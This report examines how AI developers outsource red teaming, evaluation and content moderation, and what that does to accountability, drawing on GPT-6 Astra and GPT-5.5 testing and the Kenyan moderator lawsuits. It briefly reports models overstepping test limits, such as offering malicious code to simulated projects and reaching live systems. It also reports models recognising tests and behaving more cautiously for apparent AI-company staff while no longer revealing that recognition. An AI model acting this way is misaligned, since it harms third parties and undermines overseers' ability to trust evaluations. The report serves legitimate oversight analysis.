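# Outsourcing AI safety work to third-party vendors and its effect on accountability

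## What safety work is contracted out, and what accountability requires

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems hand part of their safety work to outside organisations. Contract firms label harmful text and moderate users' posts. Security firms attack models to find weaknesses, and nonprofits and government institutes test what the models can do and how they behave. In this report, the developer is the company that builds or deploys the system and arranges this work, and a vendor is an outside organisation that does safety work for the developer under an agreement, paid or unpaid. When several organisations share the work, it is harder to tell who has to answer for an unsafe product, and to whom.

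### From safety policy to release

In a typical chain, a developer writes a policy that lists what its model must refuse to do. One vendor employs people to read text and mark passages that contain threats, abuse or instructions for violence. The developer uses the marked passages to train the model or a filter that screens its answers. A second vendor tries to trick the model into doing what the policy forbids, which practitioners call red teaming. A third runs an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. The developer reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

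Most of these links appear in the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI described the testing in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI set the standards itself. Its safety policies define which answers the model may not give, and its Preparedness Framework sets the capability levels that call for stronger protection. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested the model against 1,810 attacks that plant hostile instructions in material the model reads while it works. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

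The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention the internet, the model went beyond the exercise, for instance by offering malicious code to simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were weak evidence either way, because it had only three days and the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was facing a test. Irregular, a firm that measures hacking ability, concluded in its own publication, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model's successes did not extend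 to fully hardened targets.

None of these four organisations decided whether the public would get the model. OpenAI did.

### Work that protects and work that checks

Labelling and moderation are operational safety work because they directly keep the system safe. If labellers overlook a class of threats, the filter learns to let those threats through to users. Evaluation is usually assurance, which means checking whether a system or company is safe and reporting the result. If an evaluator overlooks a dangerous ability, the model is no more dangerous than before, but the report gives its readers false confidence, such as a developer about to launch the model or a hospital about to buy it. Bad assurance is also harder to notice, since nothing visibly goes wrong until somebody relies on it.

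Red teaming can be operational work or assurance, depending on how the developer uses it. The same attacks are operational work when the developer uses them to find and patch holes, and assurance when it publishes their success rate as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the industry's own association, groups both kinds of work under one heading. It lists three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's tests, for example by re-running them; they can test the same safety claims with their own methods; or they can supplement the developer's staff with expertise and extra hands. The Forum describes this third function as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests and adding capacity. Because it still counts as third-party assessment, a developer can truthfully report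 outside assessment when no outsider has checked any of its claims.

An audit covers more than testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit may use both. It is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and it ends in a conclusion about whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets the relevant standards. The published tests of Astra by Gray Swan, the UK institute, Apollo and Irregular were evaluations of a model. An auditor would also ask how OpenAI weighed the results and whether it followed its own framework in deciding to release the model. Brundage and colleagues consider model tests insufficient on their own because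 risk also arises from a company's hardware, security and governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it.

### Who must explain, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a professional body or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the term's frequent use as loose praise for openness or good conduct, and observers can check it against the facts. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but the definition does not require the actor to be a public body.

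For accountability, consequences only have to be possible. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office that cannot punish anyone reports to a parliament that can. An evaluator with no power over a developer could play a similar part if its findings reached a regulator, a court or a large customer able to act on them. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

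A vendor may test a model and report only to the developer, under a contract that obliges it to explain its work. The developer can question the findings, judge them poor and take its business elsewhere. This meets all of Bovens's conditions, so the vendor is fully accountable to a forum that is also its client. A person whom the model later harms cannot read the report, question the vendor or end its contract. However strict the developer is with its vendors, this does not make them accountable to the public.

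If the public is owed an account, the developer owes it, but that obligation is often weak. Bovens accepts that an actor may take on the duty voluntarily, as with voluntary audits, but the actor must feel obliged to give an account. An actor free to give whatever account it likes, or none, falls outside his definition of accountability. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information. A developer that chooses which tests outsiders run and which results are published keeps much of that freedom.

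Accountability also differs from responsibility for a task and from legal liability. A labelling firm is responsible for accurate labels because the developer gave it that job, but that does not mean it must explain a bad batch to anyone beyond the developer. Liability is a duty that a court can enforce, and courts are one of the five kinds of forum Bovens lists, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. A vendor might owe its client damages for breach of contract without ever having to explain itself to the people its mistake hurt.

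When work passes through a chain of organisations, it is hard to identify whom to hold to account. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision that involved many people. He sets out four options for a forum, which can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual for his or her own part. All four assume a single organisation. A developer and its vendors are managed separately and linked only by contracts, so the forum must first decide whether to treat the developer as answerable for the entire chain.

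According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment, which was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular. Assurance work normally fails by misleading people, but here it exposed outsiders to harm directly. Calling the cause a misunderstanding places the fault between the two organisations and leaves unclear which of them was responsible for checking the connection.

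### First, second and third parties

Developers and evaluators often describe outside checks as "third-party", which implies neutrality. Two established vocabularies define the term differently. The older one is in *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Conformity assessment* defines first-party checking as done by the product's provider, second-party checking as done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, and third-party checking as done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An external body that acts for the provider and under its control still does first-party work, as when a company hires a consultant to run an internal audit.

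Researchers who study AI audits classify them by the auditor's contractual relationship with the target. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, internal teams do first-party audits, contractors do second-party audits, and third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with their target. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same categories and calls the contractors' work "audits-as-a-service".

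| Who does the checking | ISO | *Who Audits the Auditors?* |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party |
| A contractor under the developer's control | First party | Second party |
| A contractor free of the developer's control, with no user interest | Third party | Second party |
| A regulator protecting consumers, with no contract | Second party | Third party |
| A journalist or academic with no contract and no user interest | Third party | Third party |

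Most of the AI evaluators that developers call third parties work under an agreement, so the audit researchers would class them as second parties. The label has already caused disputes. Pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, hired academics to examine its software and marketed the result as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, drew criticism for misrepresenting the findings of its contractor's audit and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Both complaints were about what the client told the public after a contractor had examined a real product.

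A contract can give outside auditors access they would otherwise lack. Journalists and academics without one mostly work from the outside, while the academics whom pymetrics hired could read its code. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors who would have deep access to confidential information, and such access usually comes through a bespoke contract. Outsiders therefore tend to see too little unless they have ties to the company.

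### Independent in fact, independent in appearance

Financial regulators have worked on this trade-off for decades, because company auditors also need inside access and work for the firm they examine. In a rule it adopted in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated independence as an objective and unbiased state of mind. An auditor with that state of mind is independent in fact. Since nobody can observe a state of mind, the rule adds a test of appearance. Even an honest auditor fails this test if their circumstances would lead a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts to conclude that they could not judge impartially.

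*The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), a later statement by the SEC's staff, repeats the rule's four warning signs: the auditor and client have a mutual or conflicting interest, or the auditor checks its own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or serves as the client's advocate. All four have plausible counterparts in AI. A vendor that helps design a safeguard and later tests it is checking its own work. A vendor that hopes for a contract on the next model has an interest in the client's goodwill. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with nearly an employee's access, needs rules to avoid becoming an employee in practice. The rule also lists specific prohibitions, but the SEC's staff warned against treating them as a checklist, since an arrangement that breaks none of them can still fail the general test.

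ISO distinguishes impartiality from independence, while the SEC's standard combines them. Impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, and independence means freedom from another organisation's control. An evaluator can run its own tests without interference and still favour a good result because it wants the next job, while a fair evaluator can have no say over what the client publishes. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

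### Two hypotheses

One view holds that outsourcing strengthens accountability because vendors pool scarce expertise. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous outside assessments, and that people with both testing skill and deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity remain rare. A vendor that works for several developers can compare them and carry lessons from one to the next, as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do. They point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Outsiders may also be freer to deliver bad news. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) identifies the conflict of interest in companies' assessments of their own models as a key challenge. The case for auditing warrants some caution, since several co-authors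 of *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that already sell or perform assessments.

The opposing hypothesis is that outsourcing divides responsibility until nobody holds it. A product can fail even if every party does its part properly: the labellers follow the guidelines, the red team tries the attacks in its contract, the evaluator reports what it can find in three days, and the developer relies on all of them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, warns that unclear scope and conflicts of interest can undermine even third-party audits.

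Both hypotheses could be true of the same contract. Bovens judges accountability arrangements partly by whether they help an organisation learn and give citizens control over it, and he notes that an arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. A vendor that reports in private may teach its client a great deal while giving the public no control. Evidence that outside testers find flaws and developers repair them therefore supports the pooling hypothesis without refuting the other. To refute the other, researchers would have to examine cases where the work failed and see whether anyone outside the contract could establish whose job it had been and make that party answer for the failure.

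## How red-teaming and evaluation services work and who pays for them

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that outside testing typically happens when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work. Many companies do neither. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card on nine companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Of the nine, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named outsiders who had tested their leading model before release. OpenAI gave the institute the most detailed answers, about GPT-5.5, its leading model in spring 2026.

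### Red-teaming GPT-5.5

Gray Swan and the nonprofit research group FAR.AI searched GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. The scope of any such exercise determines what counts as success. OpenAI also ran a bug bounty, which offers prizes for finding flaws, for the same model. It promised $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five of its questions on biological risks, and it could give smaller rewards for partial success at its discretion. The requirement for the full prize was strict, since a criminal might need only one of the five answers.

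Red teamers also need to know something about the defences. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI said this helped the institute find weaknesses more easily. It described this depth of access only for the UK institute, as part of a longer collaboration. A team without such information can still find weaknesses, but it spends more time guessing where to look.

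Gray Swan attacks models with an automated tool called Shade and through a continuous public competition called Arena, which has drawn more than 15,000 people, according to the company's own account (Link 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*). Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that in one contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all. Few developers could recruit that many attackers from their own staff. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI allowed outside evaluators more queries than ordinary customers get but still capped the number, so a team looking for a rare weakness could run out of attempts.

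The red team writes up the attacks that worked, and the developer compares them with its own policies. The developer may drop a troubling answer that no policy forbids. For the rest, it can retrain the model, tighten a filter, restrict access or accept the risk.

Outsiders often cannot tell what a company did about an evaluator's findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. The study counts only measures that a company publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding, so companies may have fixed many of these problems without outsiders being able to confirm it.

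The last step is the summary in the system card, which may reduce weeks of attacks to a single success rate. That rate depends on how many tries the testers allowed, so it can understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan's 8.5% rate for GPT-6 Astra was for 15 attempts. If attempts were independent and every attack equally hard, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, since 1 − 0.915^(100/15) ≈ 0.45. The 45% figure would be lower if some attacks almost never work, and it could be higher if attackers learn from their failures.

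### Evaluating GPT-5.5 before release

Red teamers mostly attack safeguards, while capability evaluators test what the model could do if the safeguards failed. For GPT-5.5, Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception, Irregular measured hacking ability, and SecureBio tested biological capabilities. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also ran tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods.

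That freedom is limited because each team covers only its own specialty and can decline the work. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models act on their own, chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. It had limited capacity and was already running a longer pilot assessment with OpenAI. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

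The evaluators received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during development) and later the launch candidates. Some also got a "helpful-only" version that answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. Without one, an evaluator can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. OpenAI let evaluators who needed it read the model's written reasoning, which can expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. An evaluator may therefore learn that a model could sabotage research without learning whether the developer's controls would catch it.

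No outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access before the release of GPT-5.5. Short tests and capped queries are most likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand runs, an evaluator limited to 500 runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. The model may also behave differently for the people testing it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user.

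After testing, the evaluator drafts its findings, and OpenAI reviews anything about the pre-release work before publication. OpenAI also has the final say over the system card, though it asks evaluators to fact-check its summaries. Omitting qualifiers from a summary can change what a finding means. For GPT-5.5, Apollo found no evidence that the checkpoint it tested posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models. Shortening this to "Apollo found no evidence of catastrophic risk" makes a much stronger claim, because the finding covers only one version of the model and its risk relative to other models.

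Test results can also arrive late or apply to a slightly different version of the product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests finished after it had deployed the model broadly among its own staff, while Meta said its outside tests finished before that stage. Google DeepMind acknowledged very minor fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests and before release, but its summary model card did not mention the change. Small changes probably leave most results intact, but readers cannot judge that if they do not know about them.

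OpenAI left a better public record of how it handled outside advice in one engagement. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. After a review lasting several weeks, it published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. The reviewers still depended on experiments that OpenAI had run.

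### Who sells the work

Several kinds of organisation now do this testing. Nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI combine it with published research, and some also sell services. Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI ability, says in *Support us* that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants would and puts any profit back into its mission.

Irregular and Gray Swan are venture-backed specialists. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding and annual revenue in the "millions", with OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. Developers that share a vendor can also share its problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connects Irregular to incidents at all three developers. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 and had more than 20 customers. It sells Shade to find weaknesses and Cygnal to block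 attacks, and it trains both on the attacks that people try in Arena. Customers therefore get defences informed by recent attacks, but Gray Swan has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers that Cygnal can stop. A customer that buys both products also relies on Gray Swan to test the protection it sells.

Meta also used other kinds of vendors for its Muse Spark model. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested it against jailbreaks. Both companies recruit people to write, label and grade training data, and the same people can write attacks. For work on biological threats, Meta engaged the consultancy Deloitte, the AI company Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design. Their tasks ranged from imagining how an attack might unfold to interpreting the test results. Much of this work is closer to adding staff to Meta's own assessment than to checking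 it independently.

Defence contractors also evaluate AI systems. Booz Allen Hamilton does so for clients as companies and officials look for evaluators they can trust (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It has tested 18 American and Chinese models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and concluded that a leading model could take over a network without human direction (ExecutiveBiz, *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*). It also sells AI products for cyber defence. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to speed the deployment of AI in defence, intelligence and commercial work (Intelligence Community News, *Booz Allen and OpenAI partner*). Such a company can draw on its knowledge of how clients use models, but it earns money both from warnings about AI and from its adoption.

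Some vendors offer software instead of human testers. A customer downloads a tool, runs it on an application and gets a list of the attacks that succeeded. Promptfoo built one of the most widely used such tools. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had tried it and 130,000 used it each month.

### Which testing firms have changed hands

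On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo* that it was buying the company and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI "coworkers". OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites PitchBook data valuing Promptfoo at $119 million after its previous funding round. By June, OpenAI was closing its own testing product, Evals, and directing users to Promptfoo (*Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*).

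Promptfoo mainly made tools for businesses that build on AI models, so the deal affects those businesses rather than removing an outside evaluator of OpenAI's releases. A bank that uses Promptfoo to compare the safety of an OpenAI model with a competitor's would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns. The founders promised to keep the software open source, which lets customers inspect and change the tests. Customers would still depend on OpenAI for much of the future development, unless others took it over.

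The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports that OpenAI is in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software. Talks at this stage often end without a deal.

Haize Labs had done red teaming for leading developers since 2024. *'No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, bought it in September 2026. Beacon owns 45 software companies, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms, and Haize's staff became its applied AI research group. Because Beacon does not develop the kind of models Haize tested, the sale created no conflict of interest with a major developer. But Haize's experienced red teamers now work for Beacon's own companies, so developers may have one fewer outside team to hire.

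### Fees, credits, grants and public money

OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, though some decline it because of their organisation's philosophy. Compensation can be direct payment or subsidised use of the models, for example through API credits. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. It had given the same assurance earlier that year, in answers to the Future of Life Institute about its o3 model, and said then that it paid private consultants "in some instances".

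The promise rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.5 suggest that several evaluators have a financial interest in their relationship with the company. It listed CAISI, the UK institute and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. Yet OpenAI named all six when asked which "independent" organisations it had commissioned, and the question defined independence as having neither financial nor governance ties.

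An evaluator with "no financial ties" to a developer may also still receive free computing from it. OpenAI provides API credits as needed to all its assessors, and said that neither it nor they regard the credits as a financial incentive, because assessors mainly use them for the tests themselves. This is reasonable with regard to personal gain, since a nonprofit cannot pay salaries with API credits. But a test that needs thousands of runs may be unaffordable without them, so an evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on the developer to run its tests.

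Google DeepMind pays outside evaluators for their time and says the payments do not depend on their conclusions. The Future of Life Institute found no equivalent details from Anthropic or Meta about the financial independence of their testers. Bug bounties, by contrast, pay only for results. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants therefore have a strong incentive to find flaws and no incentive to reassure the company, but they earn nothing for careful work that finds no flaw. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes bind participants to confidentiality.

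A developer can also pay an outside organization to write the test itself. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns these questions and can see all of the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 held-out questions. By holding back part of a test, the evaluator can check whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the answers. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but a developer could commission dangerous-capability questions on the same terms.

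Funding from other sources makes evaluators less dependent on the developer, but they still rely on it for access, which a grant cannot oblige it to provide. FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*) and said the mix would help it grow while keeping its independence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has invited proposals for research on capability evaluation, warned that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that stricter security will make access harder.

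Governments pay for their own testing institutes and can also hire contractors or give grants to third parties to develop evaluations, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. In practice, a project may have several sources of support. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition to attack AI agents, in which two government bodies, CAISI and the UK institute, worked with the vendor Gray Swan and several leading developers whose systems were being tested.

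### Tracing the funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for advanced models to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Developers performed 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or an average of just over two per system card.

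Several developers used the same outside evaluators, and in some cases helped to fund them. Funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The pattern was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. A few funders' decisions could therefore affect evaluators working with several developers at once, for instance if a large philanthropy changed its priorities. The concentration does not show that any funder influenced a result.

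The researchers acknowledge that the figures depend on what evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed fee would leave a link out of the map, and an evaluation that a developer omitted from its system card would not be counted. The 68% is a share of evaluations cited, not of effort or importance, so a brief outside test counts as much as a long internal one.

System cards record only part of the outside scrutiny. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined evaluations by developers and outsiders and found uneven coverage of topics such as bias, privacy and labour practices. Researchers also do much independent work without a contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that policy debates about pre-release testing overlook these researchers, who can cover more ground and respond quickly to new problems. The ICML study counts them only if a developer cites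 their work.

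## What outsourcing content moderation did to responsibility

Facebook began outsourcing content moderation in about 2010, more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moderators do operational safety work by deciding which posts stay online, whereas most AI evaluation is assurance. The comparison is still useful because moderation has a long public record of mistakes. Moderators in Kenya have also spent more than four years asking courts to decide whether the platform is legally responsible for conditions at its vendor.

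### How platforms and vendors divide the work

The platform writes the rules. Users and automated systems flag posts that may break them, and a moderator decides each case. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that more than three million items a day were flagged on Facebook. A vendor recruits the moderators, gives them desks and supervises their shifts.

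Mahlet Yilma Lemma moderated content in Nairobi for Sama, a San Francisco company. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Lemma described the work in a sworn statement, which a judge of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court summarised in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). She is suing Sama and Meta, and no court has tested her account at trial.

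Lemma had applied to be an Amharic-speaking call centre agent and learned what moderation involved only during training. She and her colleagues watched the first and last 15 seconds of each video, then decided whether it broke Facebook's policies. They had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day, averaging no more than 60 seconds each. Another moderator in the same case said the working day was eight hours. Without breaks, that would allow just under 58 seconds per item for 500 items and less than 29 seconds for 1,000. Since each video required 30 seconds of viewing, a moderator could review 1,000 items only if many of them were text or pictures.

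Quality reviewers check some of the moderators' decisions against the same rules and score each moderator for accuracy. The platform can also sample decisions to check whether the vendor meets its targets, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act now requires outside audits of the largest platforms. Sampling works well for finding careless or inconsistent moderators, but it can easily miss a bad rule, because a moderator who applies that rule correctly gets a perfect score.

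Meta, Facebook's parent company, controlled the moderators' training materials, software, performance standards, pay and psychological support, as well as how many moderators there were, according to Lemma. Meta told the courts that Sama was the employer and that it had no part in the moderators' contracts. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a client can set the conditions of a job in detail without signing a contract with anyone who does it.

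### Why warnings may not reach the people who write the rules

Moderators know the posts best. One of Lemma's colleagues spent her days reviewing Amharic-language material from the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, much of it footage of killings. She could probably have told Facebook a lot about how people there were using the platform, but she had signed a non-disclosure agreement and understood that she could not discuss her work with anyone, including her family. Sama's managers knew about absences, illness and missed targets, while Facebook's policy staff knew why each rule existed and how the platform was performing worldwide. Ordinary users knew only whether a reported post had been taken down.

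When Facebook moderated content itself, there was less separation between knowing how to write the rules and knowing how to apply them. Dave Willner, who joined the company in 2008, became one of 12 moderators working from a single page of rules. After removing posts himself, he led the writing of a 15,000-word replacement, which was still the basis of Facebook's public standards when he spoke to Barrett.

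A moderator in Nairobi had a much longer route for reporting a problem with the rules. If she noticed that a rule missed a local insult, she had to persuade a team leader at Sama, and Sama had to raise the matter with its client. She had no time to do this under her speed targets, and it earned her no credit in her quality scores. Sama also had a commercial reason not to complain about its client's rules. Lemma said she felt voiceless at Sama, and the moderators said managers had warned them not to talk about working conditions. This testimony comes from people in a dispute with their employer, and it does not establish how often useful warnings got lost.

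A direct line to the platform did not always help either. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes complaints from Ethiopian members of Facebook's trusted partner programme, local organisations that could report dangerous posts to the company. They said Facebook responded complacently, and one recalled its staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also cites internal documents to argue that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removals could hurt a measure of user engagement. If she is right, better communication with Sama would not have solved the problem, because leaving those posts up was Facebook's own policy and no vendor could overrule it.

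### The case for vendors and the case for employees

Willner remembers the move to outsourcing as "strictly a business-ops decision". By 2010 Facebook was growing too fast for its own team to keep up with users' reports. Vendors were cheaper, and Facebook could add moderators quickly without worrying about layoffs later. Vendors could also provide language skills and round-the-clock cover. The Nairobi centre served eastern and southern Africa, recruited from several countries and ran night shifts. A company with no local office would have struggled to assemble such a workforce quickly.

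Facebook had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, 4,500 in 2016 and 15,000 in 2020, most of them working for vendors. Over that period it went from one moderator per million users to one per 160,000. Google had about 10,000 people moderating YouTube and its other products in 2020, and Twitter had about 1,500.

The decisions remained unreliable. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators were wrong in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if moderators reviewed three million items. In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica had asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions, and the company admitted errors in 22. ProPublica's readers had sent in posts that they believed Facebook had judged wrongly, so that 45% is not a general error rate.

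Barrett argues that outsourcing led platforms to neglect countries far from Silicon Valley, left moderators with too little care for the psychological effects of the work, and created chaotic workplaces, with frequent disputes between moderators and quality reviewers, that led to worse decisions. He recommends that platforms gradually hire moderators as employees with suitable pay and benefits, double their number and put a senior official in charge of them. When the pandemic closed the vendors' offices in March 2020, Zuckerberg gave Facebook's most sensitive posts, including those about suicide and child exploitation, to full-time staff. Barrett saw this as support for his argument because it suggested that Zuckerberg trusted his own employees more.

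His evidence has an important gap because he relied on interviews with former moderators and had no error rates for employees and contractors doing the same work. The platforms are partly responsible, since Facebook, YouTube and Twitter refused to let him visit a moderation site, and Facebook would not tell him what share of its moderators worked for vendors. Without those error rates, the effect of outsourcing is hard to separate from that of volume, time pressure and difficult rules, because employees who had a minute for each post would probably make plenty of mistakes too.

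Barrett is more convincing about responsibility. If moderators are employees, the company cannot say that their health and training are another firm's business. Sarah Roberts, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who interviewed commercial moderators for her book *Behind the Screen* (2019), told him that outsourcing was "a way to achieve plausible deniability". She said that platforms give this critical work to precarious workers who technically are not their employees. Willner's account, in which the motives were cost and flexibility, is compatible with hers, because a company can hire a vendor to save money and later find that the separation helps it in court.

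Barrett does not object to all outsourcing. In 2020 Facebook sent doubtful claims to more than 60 fact-checking organisations, an arrangement he approved of but thought far too small. These were journalism groups and specialist websites with their own reputations, but that did not make their position secure. In January 2025, as Gathimba recounts, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using fact-checkers in the United States.

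### The moderators' lawsuits in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. Sama fired him in 2019 after he organised more than 100 colleagues, according to TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. Both companies have defended their employment practices, as ABC News noted in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

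Meta asked the labour court to drop it from the case, because its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland and it had not employed Motaung. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023, holding that it would be premature to throw out the claim, JURIST reported in *Kenya Employment and Labour Relations Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). Motaung still needed permission to serve court papers on Meta abroad. He got it in January 2024, according to an overview of the Kenyan cases by the New York University researcher Toussaint Nothias. That was 20 months after he sued.

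In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, and its moderators said 260 jobs were at risk. Sama's written notice said the company wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision, but Lemma recalled managers saying at a staff meeting that Meta had refused to renew the contract. Meta moved the work to another outsourcing company, Majorel.

In March 2023, 43 moderators, a group that later grew to about 185, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They alleged that the dismissals were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel replied that it set its own recruitment criteria. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi put the dismissals on hold while the court considered the moderators' request for longer protection. In May the court ordered Sama to pay April's wages, as Njanja reported in *Kenya* (2023).

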